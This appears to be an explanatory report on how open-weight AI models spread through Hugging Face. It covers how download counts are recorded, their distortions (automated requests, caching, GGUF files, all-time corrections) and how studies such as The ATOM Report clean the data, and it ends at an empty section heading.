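# Tracking the Spread of Open-Weight AI Models Through Model Hubs and Download Data

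## Open-weight models, model hubs and why their spread is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Current language models have from a few hundred million to a few trillion of them. The code that runs the model is comparatively short and usually public, so someone who has the weights effectively has the model.

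*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, defines an open-weight model as one that users can run on their own computers, study and modify. Customers of an online service can do none of this. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to an outside company. A researcher can read the values inside the network while it runs. A programmer can train the model further without anyone's approval, for example to improve its Icelandic or to stop it refusing requests.

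### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. They type into a website such as ChatGPT or send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the weights stay on the provider's computers.

"Open-source" is a narrower term than "open-weight", although many writers use the two interchangeably. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) reserves "fully open-source" for models released with their code and training data as well as their weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires a data recipe, which is an account of the training data detailed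 enough for a skilled outsider to build a comparable model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against that definition and found no data recipe in any of them. Mozilla's example of full openness is a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

The missing data matters to anyone who wants to reproduce a model or check what went into it, but it matters much less for measuring spread, because people download and build on the weights. The practical danger is that reports use "open" to mean different things. Luong warns that most of the models the paper describes as open are only open-weight, and Mozilla also uses "open" for downloadable weights unless it states otherwise. Two reports on "open-source AI" may therefore cover different sets of models, so an analyst should check their definitions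 before comparing totals.

Licences also vary. Some permit almost any use, while others, such as those Meta attached to its Llama models, impose restrictions. A model with downloadable weights is open-weight under either kind of licence, since the terms limit what a user may lawfully do but don't stop the files from working.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

A downloaded model is a set of files on somebody's disk. It runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot shut it down, log requests to it or install a correction. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from that page, but existing copies remain, including those uploaded elsewhere, as do modified models that people have built. If the licence allows the developer to revoke it, doing so creates a legal claim against users the developer can identify, but does not stop the model from running.

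The developer of a closed model can close an account, add a filter or retire the model overnight. Some similar control exists over open-weight models, because many people use them through cloud services, which can take a model down. Someone determined to keep using the model can still run a copy privately.

Permanence also appeals to governments. An agency that builds on an open-weight model cannot lose it to a price rise, a sanctions decision or the developer's bankruptcy. Hugging Face (2026) similarly links open weights to national sovereignty in its spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, because public institutions can adapt the models to local data under their own laws and run them on domestic hardware. These institutions still depend on the developer for the next version.

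Figures on spread therefore always come too late to reverse the release they describe. They can inform decisions about later releases and help people prepare for what models already in circulation can do.

### Hugging Face and its contents

Most developers publish weights through a model hub, a website that stores models and serves their files to users and software. The largest is Hugging Face, run by the company of the same name. Longpre and colleagues write in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the hub has been the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019.

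Each model on the hub has a repository, which consists of a page and a folder of files. The folder is version-controlled, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, so it keeps a history of changes. A typical folder holds the weights, a small configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a written description called a model card. The hub also hosts datasets and small browser applications, called Spaces, that often demonstrate a model.

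The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's mid-year report, gives 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. The August figure is second-hand, but two direct counts make it credible. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 repositories in a crawl on 28 February, and the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 in late October.

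Round numbers in announcements are less reliable. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) put the number of datasets on the hub at 500,000 in September, but *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) had already found over 800,000 in a snapshot from earlier in the year. A single model may appear in dozens of repositories at different precisions, and some repositories hold only a small add-on, so far fewer than three million models were trained from scratch.

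The chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open to every model builder. NVIDIA also publishes its own models there, so the purchase would make one of the developers being measured the owner of the main source of measurements.

### From upload to use

The Chinese technology company Alibaba publishes a family of models called Qwen. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has about 27 billion parameters. Once Alibaba uploads the model's files to its repository, other people can make derivatives, which are new models made from the original's weights. There are four common ways to do this.

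**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A law firm might use several thousand annotated contracts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, usually by small amounts, and produces a complete new set as large as the original.

**An adapter** does something similar but is much smaller. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts only a small set of additional numbers, which the software combines with the original weights when the model runs. In the best-known method, low-rank adaptation, the change to a table of weights W is the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. An adapter does not work on its own, so its user also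 needs the base model.

**Quantizing** a model stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. At 4 bits, the same model takes 13.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead. The usual technique divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale s, and replaces each weight w with the whole number nearest to w/s. With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 2, and the software reads it back as 0.2. Four bits can express only sixteen whole numbers, so the model loses some accuracy, often little enough that users accept it. Many quantized versions come as GGUF files, a format for running models on local machines.

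**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each number across the models, and it works best when they share a structure and a common ancestor. A merged model has more than one parent, so it is harder to credit to one developer.

People combine these steps. For example, one repository by the user DavidAU has a name that begins with "Qwen3.8-27B" and includes "Fusion", "Uncensored" and "GGUF". These words suggest a merge, the removal of refusals and a file for local use, but the name alone isn't proof of any of them. Linking each model to the one it was made from produces a family tree.

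Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. No weights pass between them, so the student is not a derivative of the teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, starting from existing Qwen and Llama weights. (Luong's table lists Qwen and Llama as the basis of R1 itself, which is true only of the students.) In a family tree based on weights, the students belong under Qwen and Llama, although much of their reasoning ability came from R1. Because distillation needs only outputs, the teacher can also be a closed model, which such a tree will not show.

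The last step is to run the model. On a laptop, a user might open a 4-bit version in a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. A company might load the full-precision weights onto its own server with vLLM, which is designed to serve many users at once. Hugging Face's model search has filters for all three programs. Other users download nothing and instead use a cloud service that holds the weights and charges for each request, much as the provider of a closed model does. Such a service can answer millions of requests from a single download.

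### What governments want to know, and which measurement fits

Governments now make policy on open-weight models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to Hugging Face's spring report, South Korea has named national champions to produce domestic models. Stanford HAI urges policymakers to base such decisions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy the models. Different decisions require different facts, and total downloads, the most quoted figure, provide only some of them.

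| Question | Main measurement | Needed alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose models do others depend on? | Downloads | Family trees; use outside the hub |
| How soon do dangerous or useful abilities become available without a provider's controls? | Capability lag | Tests of the particular ability |
| How do people alter models after release? | Family trees | Inspection or testing of the derivatives |
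| How concentrated is supply? | Downloads, grouped by developer | Family trees; use outside the hub |

Downloads are a natural starting point for measuring dependence, since building on a model usually begins with downloading it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, uses cumulative Hugging Face downloads as its primary measure of adoption. How useful this count is depends on what the hub records as a download, and automated software causes many downloads. Dependence can also be indirect. Suppose a ministry's translation tool runs on a model that a university fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry's download adds to the university's count, and the link to Alibaba appears only when someone traces which model the university started from.

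One capable open-weight model is enough to make an ability available, however few people download it. The relevant measure is therefore the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and the first open-weight model matching it. For example, if the provider of a closed model monitors for customers who seek help with cyberattacks and blocks them, the lag estimates how long that monitoring will matter before people can download a comparable model and run it unmonitored. Published lags are mostly based on general tests of ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

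Because people modify open-weight models after release, tracking their spread requires tracing which models derive from which. *The ATOM Report* identifies derivatives through the base_model tag, which uploaders use to declare the parent model. The tag shows that one model came from another, but little about what the new training changed. To find out whether a derivative has lost its safeguards, an analyst has to read its description or, better, test it.

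Measured concentration depends heavily on whether downloads are credited to the uploader or to the developer of the original weights. Suppose that, of 100 downloads, 40 are from developer A's own repositories, 20 are from developer B's, and one each is from 40 independent uploaders. A's share by uploader is 40 per cent. If 35 of the independents built their models from A's weights, A's share by original developer is 75 per cent. Both figures are valid. A competition authority interested in who distributes models could use the first, while a security agency worried about a flaw in A's weights would want the second.

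Activity on the hub does not measure API use, private deployment or market share, according to Hugging Face's own report, which The AI Wire's digest repeats. *The ATOM Report* therefore adds data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. Analysts can use these data to calculate a model's token share, which is its portion of all the text the service processes, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Token share is much closer to actual use than download counts are, but it covers only OpenRouter's customers. If a bank runs Qwen on its own servers, that use does not appear in OpenRouter's figures and may add only one download to the hub's.

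## What a Hugging Face download count records

Hugging Face adds a download to a model's count when a program requests one of a few designated files from the model's repository. The count does not measure how many people downloaded the model or how many complete copies they downloaded. How far it differs from those numbers depends on the program making the request, the files in the repository and a label that the uploader may have chosen without knowing it affects the count.

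### From a request to a count

Programs fetch files from the hub over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. A program sends a GET request to download a file, or a HEAD request to get only details about it, such as its size and an identifier that changes with its contents. With a HEAD request, the program can check for a new version without downloading the file.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts only requests for certain files, called query files, and that each GET or HEAD request for one adds one download. Developers often split a large model's weights across many files, so counting every file would turn one copy into dozens of downloads. The servers do the counting as they deliver files, and users' computers send no extra information.

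Suppose a researcher runs a Python script that loads a Qwen model whose weights are split across 15 files. The script first requests the model's configuration file, config.json. The server checks whether this is a query file for that repository and, since it is, adds one to the download count. The script then requests a vocabulary file and the 15 weight files, which the server sends without changing the count. The count would also have risen by one if the connection had failed right after config.json and no weights had arrived.

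Many programs use huggingface_hub, Hugging Face's Python package for moving files to and from the hub. Before fetching a file, the package sends a HEAD request for the file's details, according to the company's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*. A first download of config.json would then involve a HEAD and a GET, which count as two downloads if the rule applies literally. Hugging Face does not explain whether its servers merge the two requests. The examples below count them as one download.

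*The ATOM Report* defines a download more loosely, as any HTTP request to the endpoint that hosts model files. By that definition, the researcher's script would count as at least 17 downloads. But the report's figures come from Hugging Face's staff and the hub's public totals, so they should reflect the narrower rule. Applying the report's definition to server traffic would give much higher numbers.

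### Query files for different kinds of model

In October 2024 Hugging Face listed four default query files: config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml. By August 2026 the list in Hugging Face's *Integrate your library with the Hub* included a fifth, params.json. The rest of the rule seems to have stayed the same. In June 2026 a reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) described downloads as a count of GET and HEAD requests, with config.json as a default and the same special cases.

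Even a small addition to the list of query files can affect comparisons over time. A repository whose only configuration file is params.json had no query file under the 2024 list, so its count could start rising without any change in its users' behaviour. If a repository contains both config.json and params.json, copying all its files might now add two to its count.

The defaults do not apply to every model. An uploader can label a repository with the library (the software package) that loads the model, and a library can have its own counting rule.

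| Kind of repository | Requests that add one download |
|---|---|
| No library, or a library without its own rule | The default query files |
| NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models | Any file ending in .nemo |
| COMET, software that scores translations | hparams.yaml |
| GGUF | Any file ending in .gguf |
| Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library | model_index.json, and any .safetensors, .ckpt or .bin file in the top folder |

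Outside developers can propose these rules, and most of them are in public code. Socket's *@huggingface/tasks*, a comparison of two versions of that code, shows that the COMET rule was added in version 0.16.2. The rule names hparams.yaml, which is not one of the default files, so a COMET repository with no other configuration file would previously have recorded no downloads.

A badly written rule can also overcount downloads. If loading a model takes three files, a rule that counts all of them records three downloads for each load, so Hugging Face warns library developers to count only one of the files.

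Hugging Face counts each GGUF file downloaded, because a GGUF file contains everything a program needs to run the model and there is no separate configuration file to count. A typical repository offers the same model at several levels of precision, with one file for each. Most people download one file, which adds one to the count, but cloning the repository (copying all of it) adds one for every GGUF file. Hugging Face acknowledges this double counting but considers cloning uncommon. By the same rule, if an uploader splits a very large quantized version into three GGUF files, each download of that version adds three.

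**Diffusers.** An image generator usually consists of several networks, such as one that processes the prompt and one that produces the picture. The diffusers library reads model_index.json, which lists these components, then loads each from its own subfolder. Other programs require the user to download a single large weights file from the top folder. Hugging Face counts downloads of model_index.json and of top-level weights files, but not of weights in subfolders. Loading a model through the library therefore adds one to the download count, while copying a whole repository that contains model_index.json and two top-level weights files adds three.

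The hub may also count requests for adapter_config.json, the settings file that accompanies an adapter, as downloads. Since an adapter works only with its base model, software that loads the adapter will usually request the base model's config.json as well, which adds a download to each repository. An analyst who later credits the adapter's downloads to the base model will then count the same event twice.

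### Real downloads that add nothing

Under the default rule, a user who fetches only the weights adds nothing to the count, even if the server sends 54 gigabytes. This can easily happen when the user already has the configuration file or writes a script that requests only files ending in .safetensors, a common format for weights.

*HuggingFace model downloads are not counted* describes a model whose download count did not rise when people downloaded it through direct links or through huggingface_hub. The count began to work after the publisher made a config.yaml file mandatory for using the model. This changed which file users requested, so the rise is not evidence of a change in demand.

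A model can show zero downloads even when its repository contains a configuration file. In the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a publisher described two models that had shown zero downloads since their release in July, although both repositories contained config.json and the loading script fetched it. Hugging Face's support staff traced the problem to a "colpali" tag, and the count appeared once the publisher removed it. ColPali is one of the libraries in Hugging Face's public code, so the tag probably made the server look for a different file.

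Library labels may also explain why *Downloads not being tracked* reports counts for only some of the adapters its author had uploaded. Downloading a lone .safetensors file adds one to the count in a diffusers repository but nothing under the default rule, so two adapters from the same person with equally many users can show very different totals. An unexpected zero is a reason to check the repository's files and library label before concluding that nobody wants the model.

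### Loading a model that is already on disk

The huggingface_hub package keeps downloaded files in a cache, a folder on the user's disk, so that programs do not have to transfer them again. According to *Environment variables* in Hugging Face's documentation, the package's standard download function sends an HTTP request to check for a newer version even when the latest one is in the cache. This contradicts a reply in the colpali thread, which says that later runs use the cache and add no downloads.

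The source code shows that this check is a HEAD request for the file. When config.json is the query file, the published rule counts a check of it as a download. A developer who restarts a script 20 times can add 20 downloads to the count while transferring the weights only once.

Users can prevent the check by setting the variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE to 1, which stops all requests to the hub, or by using the local_files_only option, which does the same for a single file. The package also skips the request if the program specifies a version by its commit hash, a long identifier for one state of the repository, and that version is already on disk. These details come from code that predates version 1.0 of the package, so an analyst who depends on them should test a current release.

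Careful engineers often fix the exact version of a model so that an update cannot change their product unexpectedly. Once they have the files, their continued use of the model adds nothing to the count, while a hastily written script that requests the latest version adds downloads every time it runs. The count can therefore give more weight to experiments and automated tests than to a stable commercial service.

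The file format also affects the count. Someone who downloads a GGUF file once and opens it from disk every day sends the hub no further requests, so a month of use adds one download. A colleague who loads the original model every day with a Python script can add 30. The original repository would then look much more popular than the GGUF version, even though each has one daily user.

### Four users and their counts

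As an example of how these rules combine, four users download the same model during a 30-day period. Three get it from the original repository, where config.json is the query file, and one gets a GGUF conversion from another repository.

| User | What happens | Downloads added |
|---|---|---:|
| A company with 50 servers | Each server requests config.json once a day | 1,500 |
| A bank with a million customers | The bank copies the model once and runs it on its own machines | 1 |
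| A hobbyist | The hobbyist clones a repository with 12 GGUF files | 12 |
| A researcher | The researcher fetches only the weights | 0 |

The company accounts for 1,500 (50 × 30) of the 1,513 downloads, or 99 per cent, although it is one of four users and the bank may be running the model far more often. The original repository shows 1,501 downloads and the GGUF repository shows 12.

Now suppose the company sets its servers to offline mode after they have cached the model, so they add nothing to the download count over the next 30 days. If the other users also add nothing, the original repository's monthly figure falls from 1,501 to zero, even though all 50 servers and the bank are still running the model.

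The servers in this example need not belong to a business. *The ATOM Report* warns that automated software tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate totals, especially for small models, which take few resources to test with. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the developers of vLLM, the server software, run automated tests that download OPT-125M, an old model with 125 million parameters that few people otherwise use. Each test run can raise the count without anyone reading the model's output.

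Hugging Face's own services have also added to download counts. In an older exchange, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model showed about 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at the page. A staff member replied that the hub's hosted inference service, which let visitors try a model online, loaded the model the same way a user's script would, which raised the count. He said he would see whether the company could exclude such loads. It is unclear whether the company did.

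### The 30-day and all-time figures

Hugging Face publishes two download totals for each model. Its API, which programs use to read information about models, returns the number of downloads in the last 30 days as `downloads`. The total since the repository's creation is `downloadsAllTime`, which the Python package renames `downloads_all_time`, as Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* shows. A program has to request the all-time field explicitly, so it's easy to collect `downloads` by mistake and treat it as a lifetime total.

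The author of *Model download statistics*, an academic studying how people choose models, was puzzled when the figure for Whisper small, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, fell from one day to the next in March 2025. A lifetime total should not fall, but a 30-day figure often does. If x(t) is the number of downloads on day t, the 30-day figure D(t) is the sum of x(t) and the 29 days before it. The change since the previous day is therefore

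D(t) − D(t − 1) = x(t) − x(t − 30).

If a model gains 400 downloads today and the day that just left the 30-day window had 900, its 30-day figure drops by 500. A burst of interest at release therefore produces a drop about a month later, even if daily downloads have been steady for weeks. Readings taken a week apart have 23 days in common, so an analyst comparing them to find a trend has to account for the overlap.

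The two figures also count old downloads differently. The bank's one download drops out of the 30-day figure after a month, although its service may run for years. The all-time figure keeps that download, but it also includes downloads by people who tried the model once and deleted it. Neither figure records when someone stopped using a model.

The all-time figure should only rise or stay level, since it adds up past events. In June 2026 it fell for several popular models. The person who started *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* had recorded totals daily:

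| Model | 8 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

Any new downloads during those five days would have raised the totals, so the hub must have removed at least 1.7 million earlier downloads from the first model's count. Hugging Face staff called the drops a known issue that a team was working on, but they didn't give a cause. A fault in the software that adds up the totals could cause such a drop, and so could removing automated traffic. Until the company explains, an all-time figure is best treated as the hub's current estimate and quoted with the date.

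### Why dataset counts are not comparable

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. It counts all the files that one IP address requests from a dataset within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. As with models, both GET and HEAD requests count, but datasets have no query files.

Grouping removes much of the double counting. If the hobbyist's 12 GGUF files were a dataset and all 12 requests fell within five minutes, they would add 1 download instead of 12. If the 50 company servers shared one internet address and made their daily requests at the same time, they would add 30 downloads in a month instead of 1,500. If each server had its own address, they would still add 1,500.

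The dataset rule can also undercount or overcount downloads. Many people at a university may share an IP address, and those who download the same dataset within five minutes count as one. A slow transfer of many files can last for several five-minute periods and count several times.

The hub also changed how it counts dataset downloads in September 2024. Before then, it counted only uses of the Python function `load_dataset` and missed files that people downloaded by hand. A jump in a dataset's downloads that autumn may come from the change in counting. Model and dataset downloads are measured in different units, so adding a developer's totals for the two produces a number with no clear meaning.

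### What one count can mean

A count of one means that a program sent the hub a request about a query file, such as config.json. The request may come from a person trying a model for the first time, a server restarting or a test that runs every night. A million downloads in 30 days could come from a million people who each took one copy, or from about 1,400 servers that each check config.json once an hour (1,400 × 24 × 30 is just over a million).

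Repeated requests appear to make up most of the public total. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the download figures given to publishers include repeat downloads by the same user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses internal data that count at most one download per user, per model, per day. It reports 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, although its introduction gives 1.7 billion. By contrast, the public all-time counts totaled 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*.

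The public total is more than 20 times the larger of the internal figures. The comparison is rough, because the dates differ by about a month and the study leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Those models account for only 2.4 per cent of downloads, so leaving them out cannot explain a gap of that size. Even the internal figures don't show how many people use a model, because one person who loads it every day for a month adds 30 downloads.

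The ratio of 20 is an average over the whole hub, and individual models can lie far from it in either direction, so dividing a model's public count by 20 does not give its number of users. In the four-user example, the same rule counts 1,500 downloads for the company and none for the researcher. A public count therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of users.

Large download totals may still follow broad trends. *The ATOM Report* finds that other usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same shift from American to Chinese models. The agreement is weaker for individual developers, since Qwen leads in downloads while DeepSeek leads in text processed through OpenRouter. Download comparisons are most informative when both sides have the same file format, the same counting rule and similar kinds of users, because many of the distortions then affect both.

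Publishers can pay Hugging Face for logs of the requests for their own models. Each line records one request, including whether it was a GET or a HEAD, the country, the software and a scrambled identifier for the user or internet address. With these logs, a publisher could tell whether a count of 1,500 came from 50 servers repeatedly checking for updates or from 1,500 first-time visitors, which an outside analyst can't tell from the count alone.

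## Obtaining download data and cleaning it

Anyone can see a model's current download totals, but only Hugging Face has the full history and the record of who made each request. The cleaning an analyst can do therefore depends on the data source. Without user identifiers, for example, an analyst cannot remove one user's repeated downloads from a total.

### Four sources of download data

| Source | Who can get it | What it contains | What it lacks |
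|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of the public API | Anyone | 30-day and all-time totals for every public model | Everything before the first snapshot; any sign of who downloaded |
| Hugging Face's internal records | Researchers the company chooses to supply | Downloads since June 2020, with repeats by the same user removed | A standing right of access |
| Publisher analytics | Organisations on a Team or Enterprise plan | Daily downloads of their own models and datasets | Other publishers' models; removal of repeats |
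| Request-level logs | Enterprise Plus customers who buy an add-on | One line for each request to their own repositories | Other publishers' models |

A snapshot is a saved copy of the public download totals on a given day. One snapshot is enough to rank models, as Friedman did for the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026 in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Measuring a trend requires a series of snapshots. *The ATOM Report* uses a scraper, a program that has saved the all-time download total of every public model daily since early July 2025.

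For earlier months, the report depended on Hugging Face, which supplied download histories from November 2023 to 10 July 2025 for six organisations: Meta's Llama team, Qwen, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. *Economies of Open Intelligence* had much wider access, with weekly figures for the whole hub from June 2020. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face. The study's public dashboard uses the less precise public counts, so its figures differ slightly from the paper's.

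Publishers can track their own models more easily because Hugging Face gives them a spreadsheet with one row per repository per day. The sample in its documentation goes back to January 2021. The request-level logs also include the response code, which shows whether the server sent a whole file, part of one or only a notice that the user's copy was current. These logs list logged-in users by account and everyone else by internet address, so someone who downloads both ways appears twice, and any estimate of separate downloaders will be imperfect.

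A similarly named Hugging Face tool, *Download Analytics*, instead shows an organisation how many bytes its own members have downloaded. It does not record which repositories they used, so a company cannot use it to list the models its staff depend on.

### Why totals do not reveal their history

Even a complete series of 30-day download totals can't always distinguish steady downloads from occasional spikes. If model A gets 100 downloads every day, and model B gets 3,000 every 30th day and none on other days, both show a 30-day total of 3,000 every day, because any 30 consecutive days include exactly one of B's spikes.

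The exception is a model that an analyst has followed since its creation. Downloads before that date were zero, so the analyst can work forward one day at a time with

x(t) = D(t) − D(t − 1) + x(t − 30),

where x(t) is the number of downloads on day t and D(t) is the 30-day figure. For an older model, the analyst would first need the daily downloads for one complete 30-day period.

All-time totals are easier to use. If A(t) is the total at the end of day t, then the number of downloads that day is x(t) = A(t) − A(t − 1). If the scraper fails for three days, the next reading still gives the combined downloads for the gap, but not the count for each day. A single all-time total doesn't show when the downloads happened, however, so a model with a million downloads may have gained them all last month or in 2023.

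When an all-time total drops, as happened in June 2026, the daily difference is negative. If an analyst replaces negative values with zero, the running total will still include the removed downloads. It is better to keep the lower total and mark the dates as a correction, since nobody can tell which earlier days included the removed downloads.

Deleted models cause a different problem, because the public API lists only repositories that still exist. A history assembled from today's list omits every model its owner has since deleted. Suppose two models had 400,000 and 600,000 downloads in 2024, and the owner of the first deleted it in 2025. An analyst starting in 2026 would credit the second model with 100 per cent of the 2024 downloads instead of 60 per cent. Snapshots taken in 2024 would have preserved the first model's count.

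A deletion can also move credit from one developer to another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits a derivative's downloads to its base model, but leaves them with the derivative's author if the parent is missing from the study's snapshot of public models. The study also takes licences and model descriptions from current pages, which may differ from what users saw at the time. A scraper should therefore save this information along with the download counts.

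### Automated requests

Software can raise a model's download count without anyone using the model's output, as the automated tests that download OPT-125M do. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can find passages with similar meanings, has a much larger count. According to The AI Wire, the hub recorded 1.55 billion downloads of it in seven months of 2026, against 5,156 likes from users. That is about 85 downloads a second and 300,000 per like.

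Software must make most of those requests, but many may come from search systems in daily use that load the model whenever they restart. The small number of likes does not show that the downloads serve no use, because people tend to like new and impressive models, and an engineer has little reason to like a component that has worked for years. Only one repository is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked.

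Whatever their cause, such counts affect every other model's share. In Friedman's snapshot, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1 per cent of the total for the 3,000 models. Leaving it out would raise all the other shares by a tenth, so a developer with 20 per cent would have 22 per cent.

Coding agents are a newer source of automated requests. These are programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that write and run software on a user's instructions. Hugging Face publishes a dataset, *Agent Usage on the Hugging Face Hub*, that breaks down agent requests by product. The company's Python package detects which agent is running and adds the agent's name to each request.

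| Agent | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Codex | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| Cursor's command-line agent | 9.0% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| Unidentified | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% |

The AI Wire also reports that Claude Code's share was 44.4 per cent in July. The data are too unsettled to support its interpretation of the swings as a sign that no product dominates. Hugging Face advises against comparisons with April because agents adopted the labels at different times that month. In May, Claude Code's share fell by 61 percentage points while the unidentified share rose by 55, so some of the apparent drop may have occurred because Claude Code was not recognised.

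The dataset gives only shares, but its description includes the phrase "tens of millions of requests so far", so labelled agents had made fewer than 100 million requests in the about three months to early July. These included searches and uploads as well as downloads. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone was gaining more than 200 million downloads a month, so labelled agents account for little of the hub's download total.

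The agents' indirect effect could be larger. The dataset leaves out agents that contact the hub without the Python package. It may also miss programs that an agent wrote and a company runs on its servers, where nothing marks the agent's involvement. An outside analyst can't subtract agent traffic from a particular model's count, because the dataset doesn't break requests down by model. A publisher with request-level logs could try, since those logs include the part of each request that names the agent.

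Download counts would be easy to inflate deliberately. A script that requested config.json once a second would make 2.6 million requests in 30 days, all of which would count under the published rule unless Hugging Face screens them out. *The ATOM Report* attributes an abnormal jump in new derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam that passed its minimum of five downloads per model. This is evidence of mass uploading, but it does not show that any developer faked downloads to climb the rankings, since programs that automatically collect new files could have produced the few downloads each model needed. From public totals alone, an analyst could hardly distinguish faked downloads from those caused by a company's badly configured servers.

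### Removing repeats, rarely used models and old models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* cleans its data in three steps. The first requires Hugging Face's internal records, but anyone with regular snapshots can imitate the other two.

The study counts at most one download per user per day, so a developer who restarts a script 20 times in an afternoon adds one download instead of 20. The original 2025 version states the limit this way, and the 2026 revision clarifies that it applies to each model separately.

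The limit's effect depends on how users are identified in the records. If the company with 50 servers uses one account for all of them, the limit reduces its 1,500 monthly downloads to 30. If the servers are not logged in and each address counts as a user, all 1,500 remain. Counting each address as a user would also merge people who share an address, as happens in the dataset counts.

**Dropping rarely used models.** The study includes only models with at least 200 downloads. These 851,000 models make up 45 per cent of the 1.88 million total and account for 97.6 per cent of downloads. The roughly one million excluded models averaged about 50 downloads each, so many were probably tests or private projects that only their makers used.

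The same threshold gives a very different result in Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. The AI Wire's digest and 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese digest of the same report, both state that 85.6 per cent of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. That leaves about 426,000 models above the threshold, half as many as the study found a year earlier. The number should have risen, because lifetime totals normally grow and public counts include repeats that the study removes. Deletions could explain some of the fall, but the two calculations probably used different kinds of count. Analysts who apply a threshold of 200 should state which count they are using.

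The threshold barely affects total downloads, but it matters much more for a study of small communities or of how people adapt models. If 1,000 adapters for one base model have 150 downloads each, the threshold removes all of them, along with their 150,000 downloads. It also removes new models that have not had time to reach 200 downloads. When one of these models later passes the threshold, its earlier downloads enter the data, so repeating the analysis changes the figures for past months.

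**The rolling window filter.** The last step counts a download only if the model was created within the year before it. In this invented example, each model has the same number of downloads every month:

| Model | Created | Monthly downloads | Unfiltered share | Filtered share, July 2025 | Filtered share, February 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | March 2022 | 8.0 million | 84.2% | 0% | 0% |
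| B | January 2025 | 1.0 million | 10.5% | 66.7% | 0% |
| C | June 2025 | 0.5 million | 5.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The filter changes the leader from A to B and then to C, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Its results describe competition among recent models, so a fall in a developer's filtered share may mean only that its last successful release is now more than a year old.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* justifies the filter by arguing that old software keeps loading old models without any meaningful use. OPT-125M is a convincing example, but one example does not show how much of the traffic to older models is idle. The 2025 version attributes the surplus downloads of pre-2023 models to such software, while the 2026 revision attributes only "many" of them to it. The filter certainly removes some real use, such as a hospital's search system that has run on the same model for three years.

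The revision also repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The broad pattern of concentration over time is similar in both cases, although older text and image models strongly influence the results when there is no limit. These checks support the study's conclusion about the overall trend more than its estimates of any particular model's or developer's share.

Creation dates cause two further problems. Hugging Face began storing them on 2 March 2022, and its API gives that date for all older repositories. An analyst who relies on the API would treat BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as new until March 2023. A new copy of an old model also gets a new creation date, so it counts as new for another year. In the study's ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, stable-diffusion-v1-5 ranks second, with 2.4 per cent of downloads, although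 that image generator dates from 2022. To filter by the age of the model itself, the analyst needs the original release date.

### Removing sudden spikes

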